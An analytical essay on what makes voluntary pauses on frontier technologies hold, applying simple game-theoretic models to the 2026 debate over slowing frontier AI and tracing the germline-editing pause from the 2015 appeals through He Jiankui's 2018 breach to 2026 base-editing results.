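# What decides whether a voluntary pause on a frontier technology holds

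## What a voluntary pause is and when it pays to keep one

In a voluntary pause, the people able to carry out a defined activity agree to halt it, although no law requires them to. Scientists have tried this with several new technologies. In the 1970s biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could agree on precautions at a conference at Asilomar in California. Later calls for restraint concerned heritable editing (changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos and starting a pregnancy with them, so that descendants inherit the change) and outdoor experiments in solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In autumn 2026 the question of a pause became pressing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models of the day and the work of building them.

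By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, and said that no laboratory could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to grow more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, as Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Reporters then looked for a precedent. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (2026), written for the American broadcaster NPR, Fountain asked whether AI leaders could follow the gene editors' example, and described the slowdown as a collective action problem in which "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does". A day later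 KASU, a public radio station in Arkansas, ran *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (2026).

Gene editing is a mixed precedent for a voluntary pause. Most scientists in the field refrained from starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but in 2018 the world learned that He Jiankui, working in China, had done so. Whether the field showed how to pause therefore depends on what counts as success and on why the others refrained.

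### What separates a pause from a ban, a freeze, a treaty or a slowdown

A capable actor is a person, laboratory, company or state that could carry out the paused activity during the pause. A breach is any instance of that activity during the pause, whether done openly or in secret.

In a voluntary pause, the actors capable of pursuing a technology accept a halt, or at least go along with it. Anyone who changes their mind commits no offence by breaking the pause itself, though they may well break some other law in the process. A legal ban doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, because the state forbids the activity and prosecutes those who go ahead.

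Funding freezes are easy to confuse with voluntary pauses, because scientists often call for both and both are called moratoriums. The legal scholar Hank Greely distinguished them in 2015 in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*. He defined an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding "gain of function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. In Greely's view, this moratorium was at most "a kind of" Asilomar, since the decision came from above, even if much expert discussion preceded it. A freeze binds only those who need the money, so a laboratory with a private donor can carry on. The funder is a gatekeeper, meaning someone whose consent, money or supplies an actor needs to proceed. Journals, hospitals, landowners and chip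 suppliers can also be gatekeepers.

Cleobury's (2024) RSIS paper *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* defines a moratorium in arms control as a state's voluntary suspension of a specific military activity. Unlike a treaty, a moratorium binds a state politically rather than legally, though Cleobury adds that most states treat the two kinds of commitment as having the same effect once they have made them. A state can revoke its moratorium at any time, and because it usually acts on its own, it is unlikely to offer inspections. A moratorium can also precede a treaty. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council announced a halt to nuclear testing before negotiations began on the treaty to ban it. That treaty has never entered into force, so much of the restraint on testing still comes from the voluntary halt.

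Pacing is the related idea that is hardest to separate from pausing, because the public debate of 2026 conflated the two. It means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" while still arguing for a slower pace. Breaches of a pause are easier to identify, since a single training run or a single pregnancy from an edited embryo is enough. A company that has promised only to slow down will still be training models, so an outsider needs an agreed speed and a way to measure it before calling anything a breach. Amodei's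 first proposed step, placing evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, is an attempt to provide part of this.

Pauses also differ in how they are meant to end. An expiry term is the date or event at which a pause lapses unless the parties renew it; a relaxation condition is a stated finding or achievement that allows them to loosen its limits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two appeals from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, that illustrate the difference. The institute's open letter of March 2023 had an expiry term, asking for six months without training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its statement of October 2025 had a relaxation condition, asking for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built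 safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement set no end date, so the prohibition could in principle last for ever.

### What it means for a pause to hold

A voluntary pause is tested only when an actor who could proceed wants to, and it passes if that actor holds back. Years without a breach may therefore not be evidence that a pause works. A pause on travelling to Mars in the nineteenth century, for example, would have gone unbroken because nobody could get there.

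A voluntary pause can have three outcomes. It held under temptation if at least one capable actor wanted to go ahead during its term and none did. It was never tested if no actor had both the desire and the means to go ahead. It was broken if any actor did what the pause ruled out. One laboratory may defect while hundreds of others continue to refrain, so the record of a broken pause also includes what the others did afterwards.

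Human reproductive cloning shows how the middle outcome can be mistaken for the first. Greely recalls that almost all scientists in the field denounced it, though he remembers no formal call for a moratorium. Several nations and American states passed laws on it, and the US Food and Drug Administration claimed jurisdiction. A few people went ahead anyway. Panayiotis Zavos reported implanting cloned embryos but never reported a successful birth. Severino Antinori announced several pregnancies and expected a baby in January 2003. Clonaid, a project tied to the Raelian religious sect, claimed 13 living clones by 2004 but let nobody test them. Greely sees no good reason to believe any of these people succeeded.

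There is little sign that anyone who wanted to clone a child in those years had the ability, and the skilled laboratories best placed to acquire it mostly did not want to. It would therefore be a mistake to credit scientific self-restraint for the absence of cloned children, and a worse one to copy its methods on that basis.

Statements of intent are some evidence that a pause has faced a real test, but they are easy to make, as Clonaid showed. A proposal with a budget and a date, equipment already bought, or a permit application that the applicant later withdrew is better evidence. In the case of nuclear testing, the states concerned were clearly able to test, since they had done so before. This gives some force to Cleobury's argument that a moratorium gains value the longer states adhere to it, because they could have tested in any year that they held back. But a state with no military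 reason to test is not resisting much temptation.

Secrecy can also hide whether a pause has held. Cleobury points out that it is hard to know whether the countries with declared moratoria on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, have in fact stopped. Because an undetected breach leaves the same public record as full compliance, outsiders may be unable to tell which of the three outcomes occurred.

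### An illustration of when restraint pays

Suppose an actor could proceed and is considering it. The inequality below is an illustration with made-up numbers. Nobody has measured its terms for a real pause, and its use is to show how the features of a pause work on one another. The actor holds back when

b + r·a ≤ p·s + c

The left side lists the reasons to go ahead: b is the gain from proceeding, a is the loss the actor suffers if a rival proceeds while it waits, and r is the chance that at least one rival does. The right side lists the reasons to refrain: p is the chance of being caught, s is the sanction, and c is the harm the actor expects from its own act, such as an accident in its laboratory or the loss of control of its model. A sanction is any penalty that others impose for a breach, from lost reputation to prison.

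The chance r depends on how many others there are. Let n be the number of capable actors and suppose that each proceeds with chance q, independently of the rest. All n − 1 rivals hold back with chance (1 − q)^(n − 1), so

r = 1 − (1 − q)^(n − 1)

As an example, suppose b = 2, a = 10, s = 8, c = 1 and q = 0.02. The units are arbitrary because only the comparison between the two sides matters.

| Capable actors (n) | Chance of being caught (p) | Chance that a rival proceeds (r) | Reasons to go (b + r·a) | Reasons to refrain (p·s + c) | Result |
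|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | about 0.06 | 2.6 | 5 | the pause holds |
| 200 | 0.5 | about 0.98 | 11.8 | 5 | the pause breaks |
| 4 | 0.1 | about 0.06 | 2.6 | 1.8 | the pause breaks |

The top two rows differ only in the number of actors. The technology is equally tempting in both, the punishment is equally severe, and each rival has a 98 percent chance of keeping the pause. But in the second row there are so many rivals that an actor that waits is almost sure to see at least one of them go ahead. With these numbers, the pause holds with up to 18 actors and fails with 19.

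Better detection can sustain the pause among four actors but not among 200. Four actors hold back as long as the chance of being caught stays above about 0.2. With 200 actors, even certain detection raises the right-hand side only to 9, well short of the 11.8 needed, and with a 50% chance of being caught, the sanction would have to rise from 8 to nearly 22. This is one reason to be wary of advice to "improve monitoring" that is given without the number of actors to be monitored.

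### Two games that look alike

The weakest part of the illustration is the fixed value of q, because whether my rival proceeds depends largely on whether my rival thinks I will. The same values of b, a, p, s and c can therefore support quite different outcomes.

If all four actors in the top row hold back, each scores 0. An actor that breaks the pause scores 2 − 4 − 1 = −3 on average, whatever the others do. An actor that waits while someone else proceeds scores −10. So each actor does best to hold back if all the others do (0 rather than −3), and to proceed if any of them proceeds (−3 rather than −10). Everyone holding back and everyone proceeding are therefore both stable outcomes, even though every actor is worse off when they all proceed.

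Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a trust dilemma. With four actors, restraint is the better choice for each actor as long as it puts the chance that any given rival will proceed below about 11 percent. With 200 actors, the threshold is under 0.2 percent, so a rumour can be enough to end a pause in a large field.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor gains by breaking the pause whatever the others do. The bottom row of the table is such a case, or nearly. With a 0.1 chance of being caught, an actor that proceeds while everyone else refrains scores 2 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.2, compared with 0 for refraining, so it would proceed even if it fully trusted its rivals to keep the pause. For this to be a true prisoner's dilemma, everyone must also be worse off when all proceed than when all refrain. That will be so if each actor suffers appreciable harm from the others' breaches. The inequality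 leaves out this harm because an actor suffers it whether or not it breaks the pause itself, so it doesn't affect the actor's choice.

In an assurance game, reassurance can be enough to sustain a pause, through measures such as public commitments, open laboratories, or a visible first move by a respected rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, these measures help only if they change the payoffs by making breaches easier to detect, more damaging to the violator, or less rewarding. With the numbers above, the dividing line between the two games is a one-in-eight chance of detecting a breach.

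Journalists covering AI in 2026 used both descriptions, apparently without noticing that they conflict. Axios called the slowdown a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but any laboratory or country that slows alone risks defeat. That reasoning fits either game, because it leaves out what a laboratory would do if it were sure that the others had slowed. Taken literally, Fountain's sentence that no one wants to slow down unless everyone does means that each would slow if the rest did. That is an assurance game, which is considerably more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma.

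People who build formal models of the most advanced AI disagree about which of the two fits it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that states face a trust dilemma. In its account, a race to superintelligence makes strategic sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage, as the racers assume. But a system that powerful would give a nuclear-armed rival reason to attack before it was finished, would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and would give whoever ran it a decisive advantage over their own country's institutions too. In the inequality, whatever raises a also raises c. The argument is strong against anyone who thinks the prize is enormous and the danger ordinary, but weaker against someone who thinks the danger is manageable, as many people in the industry do.

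Roussel and colleagues try to say when each game applies. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The model produces four "worlds". If the states regard the cost of losing control as very high, both pause voluntarily ("Safe Harmony"). If they regard it as somewhat lower, they face the assurance game ("Trust"). If they fear the rival's first-mover advantage more than the catastrophe, the only stable outcome is a race ("Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma). The danger of this is greatest when the two are closely matched. In "Subversion", the fourth world, the leader pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. A mutual pause is possible under more conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Roussel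 and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. They think it is growing, because experts and the public increasingly see the danger as serious.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger, that the threat of a shared catastrophe does not slow the race, however large the catastrophe. If it would strike all players alike, whoever caused it, then an actor that waits is as exposed to its rival's failure as it would be to its own. The harm therefore appears on both sides of the decision and cancels out. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a large enough harm from failure turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with a stable cooperative outcome. Tan attributes the difference to timing,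 since Abraham and colleagues study players who have not yet started to race, while Tan studies players who already take the rival's advance for granted.

I find this less contradictory than it looks, because c counts only the harm an actor adds by its own act. When r is small, a reckless step creates the danger, so c is large. When r is close to 1, the danger is coming anyway, so c shrinks towards zero unless a second racer adds to the danger. Tan in effect assumes that a second racer adds nothing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models an AI pause between two countries, assumes the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Gan says these percentages are illustrative. Whether a second racer adds to the danger is an empirical question, and the answer determines whether fear of a shared disaster can restrain anyone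 once a race is under way. The appeal to shared danger has a much stronger basis before a race starts.

### Unequal actors and actors with convictions

The inequality assumes identical actors, but real actors differ in how far ahead they are. A pause freezes the ranking, which benefits whoever is in front. Karpf observes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. That does not make the proposal insincere, but a leader and a laggard stand to gain and lose different amounts from a pause, as in the "Subversion" world.

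A leader may also have more room to stop alone than the 2026 petition suggested. In Gan's model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader has discovered. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to absorb, so it slows down as it gets closer. A follower that starts six months behind takes twelve months to catch up. Gan takes both figures from forecasters' judgments, so they aren't evidence about any actual company. The mechanism is still plausible, and it implies that the value of a starts small and grows for a clear leader, but is large from the first day for two equal competitors.

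People also hold back because they think a technology is wrong or not yet safe. In the Berggruen Institute's *The Humility of Bioscientists*, Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, speaks of a framework that scientists would respect and of a feeling that "we're all part of a community". Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards.

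Conviction could be counted in c as harm to others that the actor cares about, but this would hide the fact that conviction does not depend on p. A scientist who thinks an experiment is wrong will not do it even in secret. But when one breach is enough to end a pause, conviction has to be nearly universal, and a majority is not sufficient. Doudna grants that not everyone shares the communal view, "but I think the majority do". If each of 200 actors has an independent 99 percent chance of sharing the conviction, the chance that all of them do is about 13 percent.

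Voluntary restraint is also hard to observe. Doudna writes that the Chinese government shut He Jiankui's laboratory, cancelled his funding and jailed him. Anyone who has refrained since then may have done so out of principle or fear, and scholars dispute whether such compliance shows cooperation at all.

### Which term each feature moves

The incentive to break a pause has two parts, which are what the actor gains by going ahead (b) and what it loses by letting a rival go ahead (a). These can differ in size. A scientist who wants to be first has a large b. A government that has no use for a technology but dreads a foreign rival having it has a small b and a very large a, and it will sincerely say that it would rather nobody had the technology. Measures that spread the winner's prize mainly reduce a. Tan finds that giving the loser a large enough share removes the pressure to deploy early.

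Verifiability, which is how likely outsiders are to detect a breach and identify who committed it in time to respond, affects p. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating can be modest. In Gan's example, a country scores 2.5 if both sides keep the pause, 3.2 if it advances in secret and gets away with it, and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and resumes racing. Undetected cheating scores 0.7 more than complying, but detection lowers the cheater's score by 2.2, so a detection chance of 0.7 ÷ 2.2, about 32 percent, removes the incentive. At that threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds about 68 percent of the time, which may be intolerable if one success is decisive. Racing also remains the best reply to a rival that races, so monitoring in this model turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side still has to trust the other to keep the pause.

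The number of actors works through r, as the table showed, and it lowers the level of suspicion that a pause can survive.

An expiry date affects several of these variables, and its effects can work against each other. If a pause will end in six months, a breach gives at most a six-month lead, so b and a are both smaller than under an open-ended halt. But every actor also knows that its rivals are preparing for the pause to end, so q may rise as the date approaches. A long pause can also lower p. In Gan's model, the computing power available to both sides keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. It takes 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, but under six if it starts at the end of the second year, which leaves the same inspectors less than half as long to find it.

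Enforcement changes s, and it doesn't require a court. In Gan's example, the only sanction is that the rival returns to the race. Tan proposes legal liability for unsafe deployment but acknowledges that after a true catastrophe nobody may be left to collect. The penalty therefore has to apply to the breach itself, before any harm occurs. Gatekeepers can act even earlier, without punishing anyone. A hospital can refuse to transfer an edited embryo, for example, or a supplier can refuse to ship chips. If the actor can't get the service or chips elsewhere, the refusal removes it from the set of capable actors, which lowers n without changing s.

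## The pause on germline editing and He Jiankui's breach

Heritable editing adds one step to a routine procedure. In ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), an embryologist fertilises eggs in a dish, and a doctor transfers an embryo to the uterus about five or six days later. To edit an embryo, the embryologist also injects CRISPR at about the time of fertilisation. A guide molecule leads a cutting protein, usually Cas9, to a chosen stretch of DNA, and the protein cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the break. It may rejoin the ends imprecisely, which often disables the gene, or it may copy a corrected template that the scientists supplied. Since the embryo is a single cell at this stage, every later cell should inherit the change, including those that become eggs or sperm.

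Gene repair with CRISPR often goes wrong. CRISPR sometimes cuts at the wrong site, and even at the right site the cell may insert or delete DNA. Zimmer (2026) recounts in *The New York Times* that in 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University edited human embryos to try to correct a gene that causes hereditary blindness. The repair failed in about half of the embryos. Some lost long stretches of DNA, and some lost the whole chromosome.

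The other main hazard is mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit, or different cells carry different edits. Testing the embryo before transfer cannot rule this out, because a clinic can remove only a few cells without destroying the embryo. If a harmful change were scattered at random through a fifth of the cells, a sample of five would miss it about a third of the time. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2020 report by American and British academies that found it "difficult to envision" a method of checking every cell before transfer. The child could pass any undetected error on to their own descendants.

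### The appeals of 2015

In early 2015 a rumour spread that someone had edited human embryos. On 12 March Edward Lanphier, chairman of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and four co-authors responded in *Nature* by calling for "a voluntary moratorium in the scientific community" on modifying human embryos, even for research, according to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*. In *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification?*, the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against creating genetically altered people, considered this the strongest of that month's proposals. Lanphier and one co-author, Fyodor Urnov, worked at Sangamo BioSciences, a company developing gene editing for patients. They feared that a public outcry over embryo editing would hold back treatments that change only somatic cells, the body cells whose DNA does not pass to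 children.

A group that Jennifer Doudna had gathered in Napa, California, asked for less. It included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, both organisers of the Asilomar conference. Its members wrote that they would "strongly discourage" attempts at clinical use (quoted in *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*), but they supported open laboratory research. Readers have disagreed on whether this amounted to a moratorium. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats* describes the letter as a call for a temporary, self-imposed moratorium. Gyngell, Bowman-Smart and Savulescu (2019), in *Moral reasons to edit the human genome*, describe it only as strong discouragement. They do report a call for a "moratorium" from the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which wanted to halt clinical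 use but not laboratory research.

The rumour was confirmed when Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China soon reported editing a blood-disease gene in embryos that could never have become babies. According to Zou, Li and Tao (2025) in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, most Western scientists disapproved of the work, while the Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended it because nobody intended to start a pregnancy. International bodies adopted the same distinction between editing embryos in the laboratory and using them to start a pregnancy.

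They did so that December, at a summit in Washington hosted by the American, British and Chinese academies. The twelve-member organising committee, chaired by Baltimore, published its conclusions through the National Academies as *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). The committee wrote that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Clinical use would also need regulatory oversight. The committee said research on embryos should go ahead, provided that nobody used the edited embryos to establish a pregnancy, and it wanted the question revisited regularly.

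The committee never used the word "moratorium". Baltimore later explained that the organisers had avoided it on purpose because it suggested fixed rules in a fast-moving science. But they did ask for a voluntary pause on a clearly defined activity, with conditions for relaxing it and no expiry date. The weak point was that the committee spoke only for itself and nobody signed a pledge, so a scientist with access to a fertility clinic could truthfully say that they had never agreed to the pause. The committee also didn't appoint anyone to decide when the safety questions were settled or what would count as a consensus, so an ambitious researcher could decide both alone.

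The US National Academies returned to the subject in 2017 with a report, *Human Genome Editing*, which concluded that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases. The report did not advocate starting at once, but it called for neither a moratorium nor a prohibition, as Zou and colleagues note. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics reached a similar position in 2018. Both held that changing the germline was not unacceptable in itself, according to *Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, and foresaw trials under strict conditions.

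The 2017 report loosened the pause in principle by moving from whether anyone should edit the germline to what conditions a trial would have to meet. It changed little in practice, since no project at the time came close to meeting them. The requirement of societal consensus also faded. The summit's organisers met again in Hong Kong in November 2018 and, in the same week that they learned of the twins, published their *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (National Academies, 2018). Its list of what might make germline editing acceptable included a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, independent oversight and long-term follow-up, but in place of consensus it had only "attention to societal effects". The organisers expected public acceptance to vary between countries. They called any clinical use irresponsible for now, but thought it was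 time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and had no medical degree or licence to practise medicine. From 2016 he worked with Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou on editing human embryos for reproduction. They targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A few people naturally carry a CCR5 mutation, Δ32, that appears to protect them against the virus, and the team hoped to give children similar protection by disabling the gene.

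The team recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, through a Beijing AIDS support group called Baihualin. The first couple, known as Mark and Grace, attended a meeting at the university in June 2017, and six more followed. The couples had a strong reason to agree, because Chinese rules normally barred men with HIV from fathering children through IVF, and the experiment offered them a way to do so. The court later found that He Jiankui got around the rules by having other people stand in for the participants at medical examinations. Reviewers found the consent forms incomplete.

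Accounts differ on the ethics approval. The trial papers named a Shenzhen hospital as having approved the work, but the hospital denied it. The court held that the three men had forged the review documents and that the doctors who transferred the embryos did not know they were edited. Zou and colleagues write instead that the institutional ethics committee failed to follow the regulations, which suggests that the committee did its job badly, not that the team bypassed it. In either case, a hospital's power to refuse edited embryos does little if its doctors don't know the embryos are edited.

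The source of the money is also uncertain. The university said He Jiankui had been on unpaid leave since February 2018 and had worked off campus without reporting the project. Provincial investigators said he had raised the funds himself. In February 2019, reporters found documents suggesting that Chinese government grants might have covered part of the cost.

Several American scientists knew something of the plan. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned by email in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant. Mello replied that the experiment endangered the child and asked not to hear more about it, but he stayed on as an adviser for months. Matthew Porteus of Stanford, who had heard about the plan early that year, said he had told He Jiankui that it was irresponsible. Porteus later sat on the committee that organised the Hong Kong summit. Two Stanford colleagues,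 Stephen Quake and William Hurlbut, had also discussed germline editing with He Jiankui. A university review cleared all three Stanford scientists of wrongdoing. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, told the Associated Press that he was present when volunteers gave consent, but his lawyers denied that he took any part in research on people. Those who objected did so privately to He Jiankui, and none of these scientists warned the public before the births.

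The twins, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in October 2018. He Jiankui entered the trial in China's public registry only on 8 November, and he planned to reveal the births at the Hong Kong summit. But Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found the registry documents and published the story on 25 November, two days before the summit opened. He Jiankui posted five videos on YouTube the same day. At the summit on 28 November, he disclosed a second pregnancy, and a third child was born in 2019.

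*People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first hailed He Jiankui's experiment as a historic breakthrough. But on 26 November, 122 Chinese scientists called it "crazy" and a blow to the reputation of Chinese science. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018), a group of organisations and individuals objected specifically that He had ignored the 2015 requirement of societal consensus. The summit's organisers listed other failings, including a poor medical reason, a badly designed protocol and secrecy.

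The medical reason was poor. Clinics could already keep a father's HIV from reaching the embryo by washing the sperm, so the editing could protect the children only against infection later in life. Even that protection was doubtful, because the team made new mutations instead of reproducing Δ32, and nobody had studied their effects in people. He Jiankui acknowledged that the twins carried working copies of CCR5 as well as altered ones, and some strains of HIV don't need CCR5 to enter cells. The team tested three to five cells from each embryo before the transfer, which could not rule out mosaicism. In January 2026 He Jiankui told *The New York Times* that the three children were healthy, but Zimmer reports that nobody has independently evaluated them.

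### The sentence and the change in Chinese law

Chinese authorities suspended He Jiankui's research the day after his speech, and the university dismissed him in January 2019. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Zhang received two years and Qin eighteen months, both with smaller fines. The judges found that He Jiankui had acted "in pursuit of fame and profit".

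He Jiankui was convicted of practising medicine without a licence, under Article 336 of the Criminal Law. Chinese regulations already forbade genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, so his experiment broke a rule as well as a voluntary pause, but no criminal offence specifically covered it. A licensed doctor might have been harder to jail for the same experiment. China closed that gap in 2020 with a new Civil Code and an amendment to the Criminal Law. Implanting an edited embryo in a person or an animal is now an offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases.

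### The 2019 call and the objections to it

Writing in *Nature* in March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a more explicit pause: a global moratorium on clinical use of germline editing. They suggested that five years "might be appropriate", as MIT Technology Review reported. The group included Emmanuelle Charpentier, who had developed CRISPR with Doudna, and two other leading figures in the field, Feng Zhang and Eric Lander. The US National Institutes of Health supported the proposal.

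Unlike the 2015 statement, the proposal called for governments to make the promise. Each would voluntarily pledge not to allow heritable editing during the fixed period. A country could then permit a particular use, but only after announcing its intention, consulting other countries for perhaps two years, publicly assessing the technical and ethical case, and finding broad support at home. With no treaty or international police, compliance would be voluntary, as The Transmitter noted. That same month, a committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a registry of gene-editing studies, with journals refusing to publish unregistered work.

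Doudna did not sign. She told Scientific American that the time for a moratorium had passed and that the field needed international requirements, with consequences for anyone who broke them. Her objection is a good one, because He Jiankui had just shown that a request does little to stop someone determined to ignore it. But a moratorium made of national pledges would have given governments a reason to pass the requirements she wanted.

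A second group of critics wanted to focus on how to proceed with germline editing. *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis* counts George Daley and Robin Lovell-Badge, who had helped to organise both summits, among the prominent advocates of bringing it into medicine. These critics thought a pause might discourage the research needed to show whether editing could be safe. An earlier objection was about feasibility. *Addressing challenges in the clinical applications associated with CRISPR/Cas9 technology* had argued that a complete ban, including one on embryo research, could not work because CRISPR was so accessible. Accessibility does make secret laboratory work hard to stop, but the argument is weaker for births, which still require eggs, a clinic and a willing mother.

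Governments never adopted the proposal as a common pledge. If they had done so immediately, the five years would have ended in March 2024.

In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to start pregnancies with edited embryos. His first plan, like He Jiankui's, was to disable CCR5, but for mothers with HIV. He then turned to couples who were both deaf because of the same faulty gene and could not have a hearing child together. He argued that parents, rather than scientists, should decide, but he also said that he would ask for permission. The Russian health ministry considered the idea premature. Rebrikov was probably able to go ahead, but his government stopped him. Zou and colleagues reported in 2025 that he had not proceeded because he had no approval.

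### How the terms shifted after 2019

Later bodies still opposed starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but in more provisional terms. In 2020 an international commission set up by the American academies and the Royal Society made 11 recommendations for overseeing any move to clinical use. A year later the stem-cell society reclassified heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". South Africa's health department issued guidelines in 2024 that Zou and colleagues find more encouraging than other countries' rules. The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, still judged both the safety evidence and the public debate insufficient.

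In May 2025, three gene-therapy bodies called for a ten-year moratorium to stop this drift. They were the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Lanphier had chaired in 2015, and two professional societies, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy. According to Undark, they estimated that research to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade". Their members treat patients by editing somatic cells, so they had the same interest as Lanphier's group ten years earlier in keeping embryo editing out of the news, though their estimate of the risks may still be right.

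National law is more uniform than these statements. In a 2020 survey of 96 countries that Zou and colleagues cite, 70 had clear policies against heritable editing, including China and the United States, and none allowed it. The remaining 26 had less clear rules or none. Many of the prohibitions are older than CRISPR. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) gives the example of the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine. The Napa group observed in 2015 that clinical germline editing was illegal or tightly regulated wherever bioscience was advanced, so the voluntary pause was never the only barrier.

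### The results of 2026

Egli's laboratory returned to embryos with base editing, a method that David Liu and colleagues introduced in 2016. A base editor nicks one strand of DNA and changes a single letter, so the cell does not have to mend a complete break. In June 2026 the team posted a preprint on edits at two sites, one affecting cholesterol and the other the fetal form of haemoglobin. It reported no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. But most of the edited embryos were mosaics, and the team thought that editing would have to happen five to 12 hours after fertilisation to prevent this.

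The study *Nature* published on 9 September made the technique look better in some ways and worse in others. Columbia's account, reprinted by AZoLifeSciences as *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), describes experiments in which the edit reached every cell of the embryo. It also reports unwanted changes near the target and elsewhere, and large chromosomal deletions, though far fewer than with CRISPR. Embryos developed normally when the scientists injected the editor as a protein, a finding that IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) also stresses. However, high levels of some editors delivered as RNA stopped development. Egli concluded that safe clinical use is not currently possible.

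Anyone who had planned a clinic around the June preprint would have had to reconsider by September. Egli expects the paper to discourage misuse for that reason. Urnov, now at the University of California, Berkeley, had taken the opposite view in June, telling Zimmer that the team was giving "baby improvers" a "how-to manual". Both effects are possible, because the paper may lead a careful company to wait for the deletions to disappear and still teach a reckless one that protein works better than RNA.

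The Columbia experiment did not break the 2015 pause, because the team started no pregnancies and the summit's organisers had encouraged embryo research. But Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories, and that the team may have broken it. Komor seems to mean something closer to Lanphier's wider pause. If so, scientists in the same field still disagree about what the pause covers, eleven years after the first appeals. Embryo editing for research was not new. Chinese teams had used base editors on embryos since 2017, and a University of Cambridge study (2026) used them that same June to find out what the gene NANOG does in early development.

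### The companies and their promises

Some company founders, as well as some scientists, now want edited children. In August 2025 Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, told NPR (2025) that her new company, Manhattan Project, would work "in the light, with transparency". NPR described it as the first company to announce such plans publicly. The company changed its name to Manhattan Genomics, lobbied to revise the American restrictions and stopped work at the end of the year after a dispute between its founders. Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. Six months later the new company was arguing that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos could outweigh the risks, as Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*.

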